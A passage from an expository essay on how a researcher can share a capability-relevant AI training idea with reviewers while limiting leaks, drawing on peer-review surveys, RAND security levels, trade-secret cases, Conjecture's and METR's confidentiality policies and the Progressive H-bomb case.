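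Research agents make the remaining trials easier. An agent is an AI system that writes code, runs it and decides what to do next with little supervision. Suppose a reader's student hears only the hint about data order, thinks of four possible rules and wants to try each on three small models, for a total of twelve training runs. A few years ago, the student would have had to write the code, fix the errors and restart the failed runs, and might well have dropped the idea. By 2026, a student could hand most of this work to an agent and look at the results later.

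The agent does not supply the computing power for a large model, and if the idea worked on small models, the student would still be as unsure as the researcher is now about whether it works at scale. So agents speed up the early steps from leak to harm, such as testing the idea on small models, much more than the last step of making it work on a large one. They still weaken an old protection, because most people who heard a clever idea used to never get round to trying it.

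### What security experts judged most dangerous

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues based their assessment of these routes partly on the judgement of 20 specialists. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed remotely in their own time. The RAND team also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each. Its final catalogue lists 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining an idea without permission. The team took 38 from an earlier RAND study of how thieves might steal model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. It added six that matter more for ideas, including elicitation, disclosure by former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder.

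The experts marked whether each attack was feasible for five classes of attacker, from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with years and up to $1 billion. The team combined their answers into a score from 1 to 5. Workshop participants were consistently most concerned about human sources. The experts judged several attacks feasible for every class of attacker. These included exploiting exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees, all of which succeed mainly because of carelessness.

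These scores are expert judgements. A score of 5 means that the experts thought an attack could work, but it doesn't measure how often anyone tries it or succeeds. The panel was also weighted towards security, including four security engineers, four security leaders and three specialists in attacks through human sources, but only one expert in AI research and one in AI safety. People who have spent their careers on espionage may expect to find it, although the RAND team reports overwhelming agreement that insiders and human sources were primary risks.

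The experts were thinking about the staff of AI companies. An outside reviewer could pose more risk than an employee because he has usually had no security training from the author and nobody monitors his devices. But he knows one idea rather than a company's whole research programme, so a spy would gain less by cultivating him. The experts' emphasis on carelessness probably applies to reviewers better than their concern about spies does.

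### What journal reviewers admit

Nobody appears to have measured how often readers leak hazardous AI drafts. The nearest evidence comes from scientific journals, which also send unpublished work to outsiders and expect them to keep it confidential. In *Misuse of Received Manuscripts by Peer Reviewers*, Taichman, Jackson and colleagues asked reviewers for *Annals of Internal Medicine* about their own conduct. The journal had recently discovered that one of its reviewers had taken an entire study from a manuscript and published it elsewhere as his own.

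The team sent an anonymous online survey to everyone who had received a manuscript to review from the journal in 2015 and 2016. Of 3,275 people, 1,431 (44 percent) replied. Among those who answered the relevant questions, 153 of 1,413 (11 percent) had shown manuscripts to colleagues without asking permission, and 26 of 1,414 (2 percent) had used information from a manuscript for their own benefit before it was published. Some had changed their research plans, some had hurried to submit their own work on the subject, and some had copied part of the manuscript.

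The reviewers' motives also matter when choosing readers. Most (93 percent) reviewed partly from a sense of obligation, but 30 percent did so partly to plan their own work and 13 percent to learn what competitors were doing. Twelve percent had accepted manuscripts despite a conflict of interest with the authors, and about a third of those reviewers had not told the editor.

More than half of the invited reviewers did not reply to the survey, and they may have behaved differently from those who did. If none of them had ever shown a manuscript to a colleague, the true share of reviewers who had would be about 5 percent instead of 11. If they had done so at twice the rate of those who replied, it would be about 17 percent. The second possibility seems more likely, since people who have broken a rule have some reason to ignore a survey about it.

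### What authors report

In *Perceptions of Ethical Problems with Scientific Journal Peer Review*, Resnik, Gutierrez-Ford and Peddada (2008) surveyed researchers at a US government research institution about their experiences with reviewers. They received 283 replies from 556 people (50.9 percent) and analysed 220 of them. Of these respondents, 6.8 percent said a reviewer had at some point breached the confidentiality of their article, and 5 percent said a reviewer had used their ideas, data or methods without permission. These are only about 15 and 11 people, so the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, at roughly 3.5 to 10 percent for breaches and 2 to 8 percent for unauthorised use.

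A larger survey found higher figures but had a much lower response rate. Ho, Mak and colleagues (2013), in *Views on the peer review system of biomedical journals*, emailed 28,009 academics at 65 universities and received 1,340 completed forms, or 4.8 percent. Of the respondents, 10.4 percent said reviewers breached their confidentiality at least sometimes, and 14.3 percent said the same of unauthorised use after a rejection. With so few replies, academics who felt wronged by reviewers could easily be overrepresented. The published results also merge "very rare" with "infrequent", so an author who had experienced one breach would probably not count towards the 10.4 percent.

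| Survey | Replies | Whose conduct | Breach of confidentiality | Use of the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taichman and colleagues | 1,431 of 3,275 (44%) | The respondent's own, as a reviewer | 11% | 2% |
| Resnik and colleagues | 283 of 556 (51%) | Reviewers of the respondent's papers, ever | 6.8% | 5% |
| Ho and colleagues | 1,340 of 28,009 (4.8%) | Reviewers of the respondent's papers, at least sometimes | 10.4% | 14.3% |

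Authors reported more unauthorised use than reviewers admitted. Either concealment by reviewers or mistaken suspicion by authors could explain the gap, and both probably happen. An author whose rival publishes a similar idea may suspect theft even when the rival had the idea first. One author quoted in American Scientist's *A Troubled Tradition* suspected a referee but "had no way of knowing whether this was so".

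The COPE case shows why such doubts are hard to settle. After a journal rejected a manuscript, its author met someone at a national conference who asked about the unpublished paper. The author suspected a reviewer. The editor asked the journal's two reviewers, who both denied sharing it. But two other journals had already rejected the paper and a fourth was reviewing it, so if each used two reviewers, eight people had read it, besides the editors and anyone the reviewers had consulted. The case ends without anyone identifying the source. The author learned of the possible leak only because the stranger happened to mention the paper.

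### Why these figures are not the risk for one draft

All three surveys count people rather than manuscripts. Resnik and colleagues asked whether each problem had ever happened. The published summary of the *Annals* survey gives no time limit for the reviewers' admissions, so they probably cover a whole career. Nearly half of that survey's respondents had reviewed and published more than 50 manuscripts.

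The same 11 percent is therefore compatible with very different risks. Suppose every reviewer had handled 50 manuscripts. If each person who admitted showing manuscripts to colleagues had done so only once, reviewers would have shared about 0.2 percent of all manuscripts. If those people had shared one manuscript in five, the share would be about 2 percent, and if they had shared every one, it would be 11 percent. An author who uses 11 percent as the chance that a given reader will share her draft is using the highest of these estimates.

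The Center for Scientific Review's *Reviewer Feedback on CSR's Review Integrity Training Module* (2023) gives a figure for a fixed period, though for grant applications. Of 6,206 NIH reviewers who answered questions after an online training course, 12 percent had encountered or suspected at least one breach of the rules in the previous year. These breaches include attempts to influence a review and conflicts of interest as well as breaches of confidentiality. Reviewers most often mentioned a minor breach, in which someone let slip during a panel meeting that they had reviewed an earlier version of the same application. Several people on one panel could also have noticed the same incident, so the figure isn't a rate per application either.

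The NIH survey is more useful for showing how much goes unreported. Of the reviewers who suspected a breach, 59 percent did not contact an official about it. An agency that relied on complaints would not have heard from these reviewers, and it would also have missed any breaches that no one noticed.

Other gaps also lower the survey figures. Reviewers may forget an old lapse or prefer not to admit it, even anonymously. Some will not have counted getting a student's help as sharing. Authors can report only the leaks they discover, and a reader who quietly changes his research plans leaves no evidence. But authors' false suspicions raise their figures, so only the reviewers' own admissions are likely to be underestimates overall.

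It is harder to say whether the readers of a hazardous draft would leak more or less than journal reviewers. The researcher has chosen her four colleagues herself and can explain why secrecy matters, which should make them more careful than strangers. But a trick that saves a fifth of the computing power is more tempting to use than most medical findings, and easier to remember. The surveys of journal reviewers also date from before the spread of chatbots, and they leave out much of what people say aloud, because a reviewer who had described a manuscript to a friend could have truthfully told Taichman and colleagues that he had never shown it to anyone.

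## When a reader reports the draft or works for a competitor

Carelessness explains many of the leaks described so far, but a reader may also pass a draft on because he thinks he should. He might tell his own employer about the idea or alert a government to a danger. The author can also get into trouble with her own employer for sending the draft out, if a reader mentions it or the employer searches her files. Even an honest and careful reader who has promised discretion may disclose the draft if he believes another duty comes first.

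### What a reader owes an employer

Of the researcher's four colleagues, the one at the AI company is in the most awkward position. Under American law, an employee owes his employer a duty of loyalty, which broadly means putting its interests ahead of his own and other people's in matters connected with his job. This can include passing on information relevant to his work, unless doing so would breach a stronger duty to someone else. If he read the draft as a favour and nobody mentioned secrecy, he may have no stronger duty. If he agreed beforehand to keep it confidential, he has a better reason not to pass it on, though his manager may ask why he agreed. The details vary with the country and the contract, and few people check either before reading a friend's draft.

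Technology companies also commonly have employees sign an invention-assignment clause, which gives the company the rights to what they invent while working there. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) against one of its former engineers opens by claiming that he broke such an agreement, which also covered confidential information. The clause would not give the colleague's employer the researcher's trick, because the colleague did not invent it, but it might give the employer his improvements. Suppose he sees that the trick will fail in large models and suggests a change to the training settings that would make it work. The company may own that suggestion, and he may have to disclose it, which he can hardly do without explaining the trick. California exempts inventions that employees make on their own time with their own equipment, unless the invention relates to the employer's business, as a cheaper way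 to train a language model plainly does at an AI company.

### The best judges work where the idea is most useful

The researcher most wants to know whether large developers already use her trick and whether it works at scale. People who work for large developers are the most likely to know, but their employers could use the trick immediately. This is the central difficulty in choosing readers for a capability-relevant draft. Her university colleagues are safer readers, but they may be guessing almost as much as she is.

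The colleague at the company may not be free to answer either. His employer probably keeps secret how it orders its training data, so telling her "we've done that for years" would itself be a leak. She could explain the whole trick to him, only for him to politely decline to comment. A vague reply that the idea seems "not very worrying" would be more useful, but she would have to guess whether he meant that it is old or doesn't work.

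Someone who has recently left a large developer knows how such companies train models and no longer has a manager there to inform. However, he has usually promised to keep his former employer's secrets, and his knowledge will soon be out of date. He may also have left to join or found another AI company, so the sender would need to find out what he does now before treating him as an outsider.

### Why some companies refuse to hear ideas

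A reader cannot unlearn the draft, so his employer has reason to worry too. If the company is already working on the same technique, or discovers it a year later, the researcher may believe the company stole hers, and her email to its employee will look like evidence. This is one reason many companies refuse unsolicited ideas sent in confidence, or say in advance that they will not keep them confidential.

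Engineers sometimes deal with a similar problem by setting up a clean room, where people who have never seen a rival's design build their own version. A company can keep the colleague out of such a project only if it knows what he has read, so it may want him either to report the draft or never to open it. If he asks the company's lawyers which to do, they will learn that the draft exists, and perhaps what it is about.

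### When a reader changes jobs

Choosing readers by their current employer may not protect a draft for long, because someone with no connection to an AI company today may join one later. If each of the three colleagues outside industry has a one in ten chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that at least one of them moves within two years is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47 percent. The one in ten is a guess, and a move does no harm if the trick has passed its shelf life by then.

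California, where several leading AI companies have their headquarters, makes such moves easy. The state voids agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Its courts also reject the doctrine of inevitable disclosure, which lets a company in some other places argue that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job. Mondaq's *XAI V. OpenAI* (2026) explains that a company suing over a trade secret in California must show that the defendant actually acquired, disclosed or used the secret, not just that it hired someone who knew it.

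xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran into this rule when it tried to hold OpenAI responsible for the conduct of a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. xAI sued Li himself in August 2025, alleging that he had taken secrets about its Grok chatbot to bring to OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claimed that he had admitted this in writing with a criminal lawyer present. Li has denied wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reports that his lawyer conceded that the judge would issue a temporary restraining order, but worried that parts of it could incriminate Li in a potential criminal case. Such an order restricts what someone may do while a case continues and does not establish that he took anything.

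In September 2025, xAI brought a separate suit against OpenAI, accusing it of misappropriating source code and other secrets as xAI employees left to join it. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. The new version centred on xAI's allegation that Li, in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him, disclosed its techniques for reinforcement learning and for improving a model after its main training. On June 15, Lin dismissed that version permanently. Stempel (2026) reports in *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* that she held that employers routinely ask candidates about past work, and that xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal anything confidential or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. OpenAI says that Li never worked for it and that it never acquired xAI's secrets.

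MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reported in July that xAI had appealed the dismissal to a federal appeals court. On September 30, a judge refused OpenAI's request for $1 million in legal fees, ruling that xAI's allegations fell short but were not "objectively specious", according to Konnath's *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026). The rulings in OpenAI's favour concern OpenAI's liability and leave open whether Li disclosed anything.

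For the author of a draft, the most important part of the decision concerns passive receipt. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* (2026) explains that even if Li did disclose secrets, Lin did not think OpenAI had misappropriated them merely by listening. xAI also alleged that Li had shown or read out a slide marked "confidential", but OpenAI's engineers could have thought the word referred to the recruitment process. Suppose one of the university colleagues interviews at an AI company next year and mentions the trick when asked about data ordering. On Lin's reasoning, the company would not be liable just for hearing it. It might be liable if it knowingly used a secret, but the researcher would have to prove the use, which the finished model would not show. She also wants to stop the idea from spreading, and a court could at best compensate her after it had spread.

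### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

An author's employer may object to her consulting outsiders, even if none of them passes the draft on. The best-known example in AI is Leopold Aschenbrenner, who joined OpenAI in 2023 to work on controlling future systems much more capable than people. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024. Woo and Palazzolo broke the news in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, citing one unnamed person. Goldman (2025) also gives leaking internal information as the official reason in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy into profit*.

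Most of the rest comes from Aschenbrenner himself, who described the events two months later to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner*. He said that in 2023 he spent a day writing a brainstorming document about the preparedness, safety and security measures the world would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people. He checked it for sensitive material, removed a reference to a future computing cluster, and then shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. The version he shared still had a link to internal slides, but the researchers couldn't open it.

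He said that when he and others pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, the company pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness. He did not think the dates were sensitive, because OpenAI had already announced a four-year planning horizon for his team and its chief executive often said similar things in public. The announcement supports him on the dates, although a company might still object to an internal document that described its plans. He also said that sharing safety ideas with outside researchers for feedback was "totally normal" at OpenAI at the time.

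Aschenbrenner did not think the document was the main reason for his dismissal. In 2023 he had written a memo calling OpenAI's security inadequate against foreign theft of its models and algorithmic secrets. After what he described as a major security incident, he sent the memo to some members of the board, and the company's human resources department gave him a formal warning. He said OpenAI later told him this warning was why it was dismissing him instead of warning him again. By his account, the company also objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders and accused him of being unforthcoming because he could not at first remember who had received the brainstorming document.

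OpenAI disputes his explanation. Goldman reports a spokesperson's statement that the security concerns he raised internally, including with the board, "did not lead to his separation". The spokesperson also said that the company disagreed with many of his claims about its security and his departure. OpenAI said in a further statement, which Futurism's *Puppet Masters* relays from Business Insider, that it shared his commitment to building safe AGI but disagreed with how he had described its work. In these statements, OpenAI contradicts his view of the motive but does not say whether the document was confidential or whether such sharing was normal. He is therefore the only source for his description of the document, the redactions and the disputed line, and later articles that repeat the interview add no independent support.

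If he described the investigation accurately, no reader reported him. OpenAI searched his digital records and found the document, which he had shared from his work account. His own judgement of what was sensitive didn't protect him either, because he removed the reference to the computing cluster but left in the line OpenAI objected to. By his description, the document contained no code or training recipe, so an author can get into trouble over a draft that poses little risk of speeding up AI.

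There may be other cases like Aschenbrenner's that are unknown because the employees signed nondisclosure agreements. Aschenbrenner told Patel that he turned down equity worth nearly a million dollars because accepting it would have meant signing one.

### How a draft about the hydrogen bomb reached Washington

A reader may also decide that the danger is too serious to leave to the author. In 1978, Howard Morland, a freelance writer who wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, began researching an article for *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, on how hydrogen bombs work. He had no security clearance and worked from encyclopedias, interviews with physicists and tours of weapons factories. He also consulted George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who used to challenge his graduate students to figure out the bomb's design. Morland showed him an early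 drawing, and Rathjens said he didn't think it would work.

In January 1979, Morland sent a manuscript and a new drawing to his editor, Sam Day. The next month, Morland (2005) recalled, he learned that Day had sent copies of the drawings to Rathjens, who had already forwarded them to Washington so officials could decide whether they were secret. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which Rathjens had recently chaired, cited press reports that he was the first to alert the Department of Energy. According to the same reports, he had called the magazine's editors beforehand to warn them that publication could lead to tighter restrictions on the press.

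The department had unusual legal power over the article. EBSCO explains that under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapon design is "born secret", meaning it is classified from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Officials met the editors on March 2 but reached no agreement. Later that month, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from publishing the article. *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* reports that he also ordered the magazine to account for every copy and keep Morland's notes, sketches and tapes safe.

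Experts disagreed about the ban on publication. Morland's *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* recounts that the judge cited an affidavit from Hans Bethe, a celebrated physicist who supported the ban, while Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at a government laboratory, became the star witness for publication. Both men knew the subject far better than the author did, but more review did not settle the question.

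The ban lasted six months, and in that time the case drew attention to the secret it was meant to protect. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a weapons report on an open library shelf and posted copies to newspapers. Someone sent Morland an anonymous envelope containing an old article with a similar diagram. Chuck Hansen, another outsider, wrote an open letter with his own theory of the bomb. The government dropped the case after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject in September. *The Progressive* published Morland's article unaltered in its November issue, and a month later it printed his corrections, some of which he had worked out from the government's court documents.

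*H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks* (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979) reported that Energy Department officials suspected sympathetic scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers, who insisted they had used only public information. The officials wanted the Justice Department to consider prosecutions. A report about one manuscript could therefore bring suspicion on people who had never read it.

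The result does not show that Rathjens was wrong to act. He could not have known that a lawsuit would follow, and the government's decision to fight in public probably did more than his report to spread the information. Morland also wanted a test case by then, so he had less reason than most authors to withdraw quietly. But once Rathjens had sent Washington the drawings, he had no control over how officials used them.

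### Whether a reader may report

The strongest argument for letting readers report is that the author may be mistaken or reckless. Suppose a draft explains how to make a model plan cyberattacks, and its author intends to post it despite every reviewer's objections. It would be unreasonable to expect the reviewers to stay silent because they promised to keep the draft private. Some readers also have a legal duty to report, such as government employees who come across classified material. In a June 2024 statement, current and former OpenAI employees called for stronger protection for whistleblowers, according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*.

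But the unilateralist's curse applies to reporting as well as publishing. If four readers each had a 5 percent chance of mistaking a harmless draft for a dangerous one and reporting it, and they judged independently, the chance of at least one false report would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. A report also exposes the draft to more readers, some of whom may want the capability for themselves. Authors who expect their reviewers to report them may consult nobody, so the most dangerous drafts would get the least scrutiny.

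A reader should be free to report a serious danger, and the case that he has a duty to report it is stronger when the harm is larger and more immediate. In most cases he should speak to the author first, as Rathjens reportedly spoke to the editors, unless a warning would help her cause the harm sooner. He can usually tell an official the kind of danger without revealing the method, and give more detail only if the official needs it. Telling a manager at an AI company is different, even if the reader's concern is sincere, because it gives the idea to people who can profit from it.

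A reader has little reason to report the researcher's trick to the government. It does not directly enable an attack, and the United States has no "born secret" rule for AI training methods, so an official who received it might have no power to stop it from spreading.

### What to settle before sending anything

The researcher should first check whether she may share the draft. Her university may have a claim on its staff's inventions, and a company that funds her laboratory may have a contractual right to see results before outsiders do. Aschenbrenner says he relied on what people at OpenAI normally did, but he lost his job anyway. Written permission from someone entitled to give it is safer than relying on custom, but her request should describe the draft without explaining the trick.

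She should then ask each possible reader, before telling him anything about the idea, who employs him, whether he advises or owns part of an AI company, and whether he expects to change jobs soon. She should also ask whether he would have to tell anyone about a method that made training cheaper, and who would own any improvements he suggested. He may not know the answers, and checking with his employer could attract attention, so he should be able to decline without giving a reason.

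The researcher and her reader should also agree on what he will do if he thinks the draft is dangerous, including whether he will contact her first and how much he would tell an official. Anyone else who has a copy needs to follow the same arrangement. Morland knew Rathjens, but Morland's editor sent Rathjens the drawings. If the researcher has a co-author, the two should therefore agree that neither will choose a reader without asking the other.

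## Need-to-know sharing

Under the need-to-know rule, each person receives only the information that his task requires. This limits what a reviewer can pass on, even if his employer asks him about the work or he later changes jobs. The researcher with the training trick would decide what she wants each colleague to judge and show him only enough to judge it. A few AI organisations have published rules like this, written mainly for their own staff, but an author can adapt them to outside reviewers.

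### Conjecture's levels and access lists

Conjecture, an AI safety company in London, posted its *Internal Infohazard Policy* online in July 2022, four months after its founding. The policy covers information that could bring AGI closer, including new code, techniques and theories for training networks faster, so it would have covered the researcher's trick. Conjecture also told its staff not to reveal that the company used, or was interested in, a published technique for faster training, because this would draw attention to the technique. The policy gives examples like these but no test for deciding whether an idea is dangerous. Staff were to take doubtful cases to the project's leader or a coordinator.

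Conjecture classes every project as public, private or secret. Anyone may hear about a public project. A private project may be shared with members of named groups, such as the staff of two organisations. A secret project may be shared only with specific individuals, who can include people outside the company. Conjecture advised its staff to use the private level sparingly because its boundaries are vague. A professor who thinks "confidential" means "within my group" is treating a draft as private when its author may have meant it to be secret.

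Where possible, Conjecture applied these levels to whole projects or code repositories, since people can keep track of one secret more easily than a hundred. But this also makes harmless material secret. If the researcher labelled her whole draft secret, she would also restrict access to her findings on models whose inner workings are easier to understand.

Each secret or private project has an access list, which records who knows about it and which facts they may mention more widely. Everyone who knows a secret must agree in writing before a fact is listed as shareable, and everything else related to the project stays secret. When a project becomes secret, people who have stopped working on it are still listed as knowing about it. Conjecture conceded that the list is itself a minor security hazard, presumably because it would show a thief whom to approach.

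The coordinator has access to every secret and private project. Connor Leahy, the chief executive, was the coordinator in 2022. Employees could ask him to make a new project secret, and he had to justify any refusal. He also needed to know what the company was working on and what it was deliberately leaving alone.

### Adding a person and releasing an idea

Anyone who knows a secret may propose telling someone else. The proposer first talks to the project's leader and then informs everyone on the list, so that they can object. The coordinator decides if anyone objects. He can also refuse when nobody does, but should only do so if he has private information about why the new person would be a bad choice.

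Under this procedure, a reader of the researcher's draft could not share it with a doctoral student on his own authority. Her other readers would also have a chance to mention that the student starts work at an AI company in the autumn. But she would have to tell each reader who the others are, which she may not want to do.

The rules for making an idea less secret are stricter. A secret becomes private only if every member of the project and the coordinator agree. To make a private project public, all members must agree, and then a strong majority of trusted people outside the company must approve. Conjecture was still recruiting these advisers when it posted the policy, and named Paul Christiano and three other alignment researchers as possible advisers. The policy gives no direct route from secret to public, so an idea would have to pass through both stages.

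Conjecture also told staff to share secret and private information aloud by default, because writing leaves traces, often automatically and without the writer's knowledge. According to the policy, Google Docs keeps deleted text in a file's editing history, so anyone who has to send such a document outside should share a version without that history. Speech gives less protection to a technique that fits in three sentences than to a long procedure, and an AI notetaker on a video call would create a written copy.

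Much of Conjecture's policy concerns awkward conversations. If someone at a coffee break describes an idea close to a secret project, an employee may listen and find out how far the other person has got, but must not join in, even if they may never meet again. An employee who lets something slip should consult the coordinator before asking the listeners to keep it secret, since the request might show them that the remark mattered. When someone asks directly, employees should admit that they follow a secrecy policy. Elsewhere, though, Conjecture advised them to avoid implying that dangerous information exists and to talk about other work instead, which would take some practice to do while also admitting to the policy.

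### Objections, and whether the policy is still in use

One commenter on Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* thought it would slow the company down. The commenter objected to decisions by consensus and wanted a single person to own each decision, perhaps with a veto for a large enough group. They also expected consulting outsiders to take months instead of days, and suggested asking the advisers to commit to answering within a month.

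The same reader worried that a busy coordinator would keep a team from getting feedback. A team might finish two months late because it was waiting for permission to consult three people, each of whom would have sped up the work. The reader proposed that the coordinator say on the same day whether someone could hear about a private project, decide within two days whether someone could join a secret one, and give a view within five working days on changing a project's level. The reader also wanted a second person to know all the secrets, so that the chief executive would have someone to discuss the company's whole strategy with.

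Another reader pointed out that if everyone who knows a secret must agree to relax it, relaxing it becomes harder as more people learn it. If each person independently had a 90 percent chance of agreeing, three people would all agree 73 percent of the time and ten people only 35 percent. This is odd, because a secret known to ten people is already less secure than one known to three, so there is less to gain by guarding it. The rule also gives every member a veto, which can hold back useful ideas, as with outside reviewers.

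Conjecture does not appear to have answered these objections. A later edition of the policy on its website, *Information Hazard Policy* (2022), keeps the date of July 2022 but identifies the coordinator's successors by job title instead of by name and omits the list of possible advisers. It retains the unanimity rule, the single coordinator and the outside consultation. The original text was still on the site in August 2026, but Conjecture does not seem to have said whether its staff still follow it, so it is safer to treat the policy as a record of what one company decided in 2022.

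In *Conjecture*, a review of the company's first eight months, Leahy, Black and colleagues (2022) reported that the policy bound every employee. They said many people had praised it, but no other organisation had yet publicly committed to anything similar, and they knew of only one that had done so privately.

### METR's codenames and practice questions

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a description of its confidentiality measures as of February 17, 2026. AI companies sometimes give METR access to models before release, so it mainly guards other organisations' secrets, whereas Conjecture wrote its policy to protect its own ideas. METR has six confidentiality levels, from public to siloed within the organisation, and puts the level at the start of document and chat channel names so that nobody has to remember it.

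METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is, and they call the model's developer "the playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating the model can generate or see its answers. They also work in a secret copy of METR's code that other staff cannot open.

METR has new employees practise answering sensitive questions in live one-to-one sessions, using standard replies it has prepared. One of Conjecture's readers had suggested vetting such replies in advance. METR also logs and reviews slips and near misses, and praises people who handle secrets carefully. It has not published the number of slips, so outsiders cannot tell how well the system works. Still, an organisation that records near misses can learn from them before anything leaks, and readers who expect praise instead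 of blame are more likely to admit mistakes.

METR's list of easy mistakes is useful to anyone with a draft. A meeting's title may appear on the screen outside the room. Someone may overhear a discussion through a thin wall, or infer something from an employee's forecasts on a public prediction market. Even saying that METR lacks access to a certain model narrows down which one it does have. Similarly, if a friend asks the researcher whether her discovery concerns architecture and she says no, he can rule out one possibility. She could give the draft a meaningless name in emails and calendar invitations, and decline to answer such questions from the start.

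### From informal discretion to separate buildings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how a company could separate its secrets at five levels of security, each designed for a more capable attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should mostly stop | How the company separates its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | No separation, so any employee can open any team's files |
| 2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it |
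| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Compartments with codewords and access lists, which software enforces and monitors |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state-backed groups | Different encryption keys for each compartment |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated facilities, with staff who work in only one top-level compartment |

They follow one request through these levels. An employee wants to know how another team's training recipe depends on the data. From the second level up, she receives only the summary described earlier. At the second level, her manager asks the other team's leader, who uses his judgement. At the third, someone with access to the recipe's compartment prepares the summary, and a monitoring system logs the transfer and raises an alert because it is the first between the two teams. At the fourth, two people must approve it. At the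 fifth, she does not know who works on the recipe. Her request goes through administrators who cannot see the technical content, and the summary reaches her compartment on a storage device under a rule that requires two people to be present.

The fifth level also rules out remote work on these secrets, restricts travel and may require staff to live on site. The experts RAND consulted strongly agreed that companies need compartments to protect ideas. They disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worth the lost productivity, and their answers depended on how valuable they thought the ideas were.

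A university researcher can manage roughly the second level, along with a written access list. She cannot install monitoring software on her colleagues' laptops, and she cannot use encryption to isolate what they remember from her draft. She can still apply the principle behind the higher levels, which is to reduce the number of people who know the whole idea. If each reader has only one piece of it, an intruder who breaks into one reader's email finds only that piece.

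### Grading the parts of a document

Different parts of a draft can have different levels of secrecy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes three tiers of disclosure in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, its scheme for reporting tests of whether AI models could help someone build a biological weapon. The public may see the research question, a general account of the methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks may also see detailed methods and a full description of the threat. Specific weaknesses that would let someone misuse a model go only to those responsible for fixing them, such as its developer or a government agency.

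An item's tier can change with the results. A main finding is normally public, but not if it confirms a new biological threat. Developers may share a model's weakness more widely once they have fixed it, or after a set period, such as 12 months. Many of the experts wanted to publish the techniques that testers use to strengthen a model before testing it, but the Forum found too little consensus and left the details to trusted networks. Some argued that developers who claim a model lacks a dangerous ability should reveal more than usual, so that outsiders can check the claim.

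The researcher could grade her draft in this way. She might publish her findings on the models' inner workings, share the performance curves with a few colleagues, and keep the ordering rule and code to herself. However, she should not count other AI developers among her trusted networks, although the Forum does. They have good reasons to prevent a biological attack, but they are also best able to profit from a cheaper way to train a model.

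### Showing the draft in stages

The researcher can combine these methods by starting with the least revealing question and stopping once she has her answer. Each stage protects more of the idea than the next, but there is also something the reviewer can't judge at each stage.

Her colleague at the AI company is the most likely to know whether developers already use such tricks, but his employer could also exploit hers soonest, so she asks him only whether people still find large savings in the way they train models. She names four areas, one of which is data ordering. If he knows nothing else about her work, he has a one in four chance of guessing which area matters. If his employer allows it, he can tell her how crowded each area is and perhaps how quickly its ideas go out of date. He cannot judge whether her rule is new, whether it works or how much harm releasing it would do.

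If his answer does not settle the matter, she can show her colleague at the nonprofit the claim without the method. She tells him that a change to training saves a fifth of the computing power on three small models, and shows him the curves without mentioning data. He can ask whether she tuned the ordinary models as carefully as the improved ones, and whether the saving persists when she repeats the runs. He can also estimate how much harm the trick would do if it worked at scale. But he has to take her word that the change is real and simple, and he cannot tell whether it will work in larger models, whether somebody has published it, or how soon others will find it.

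Next, she can show the method to one reader, perhaps the university colleague with the most experience with larger models. He can judge the whole draft, but nobody else can check his judgement of the method. Under the averaging model described earlier, one reviewer improves her decision less than three would, though the colleagues who saw less also help a little.

She might instead split the draft, giving the mathematics to one reader, the experiments to another and the interpretability work to a third. Each can find mistakes in their own part, but none can check whether the experiments test what the mathematics describes. Each part also has only one checker, and the NeurIPS experiments showed how much even a whole committee can miss. The readers must not compare notes, or they will put the idea back together. Splitting also works badly for a trick that can be described in three sentences,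 since half of it would either be useless to a reviewer or strongly hint at the rest.

A researcher can avoid emailing a copy of the draft by showing it to the reviewer in person. The reviewer leaves his phone outside, spends an afternoon reading a printout in her office, and gives the pages back. He can follow the argument and ask questions, but he cannot run the code, and he cannot search for earlier work without typing the idea into a search engine. This makes it hard for him to judge whether the idea is new, which is one of the things she most wants to know. He may also feel hurried. She can ask him to think about it for a week before giving his opinion, but he will then have to remember the details.

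Under a no-copy rule, the reader also destroys his notes and gives his verdict aloud. He then cannot check whether a revised draft corrects the faults he found, and the researcher has no written review to show a co-author or consult a year later. Neither of them has a record if a dispute arises about what he saw, so she should at least note on her access list the date and the stage he reached. If a reader needs to keep the text, the researcher can give him a traceable copy instead.

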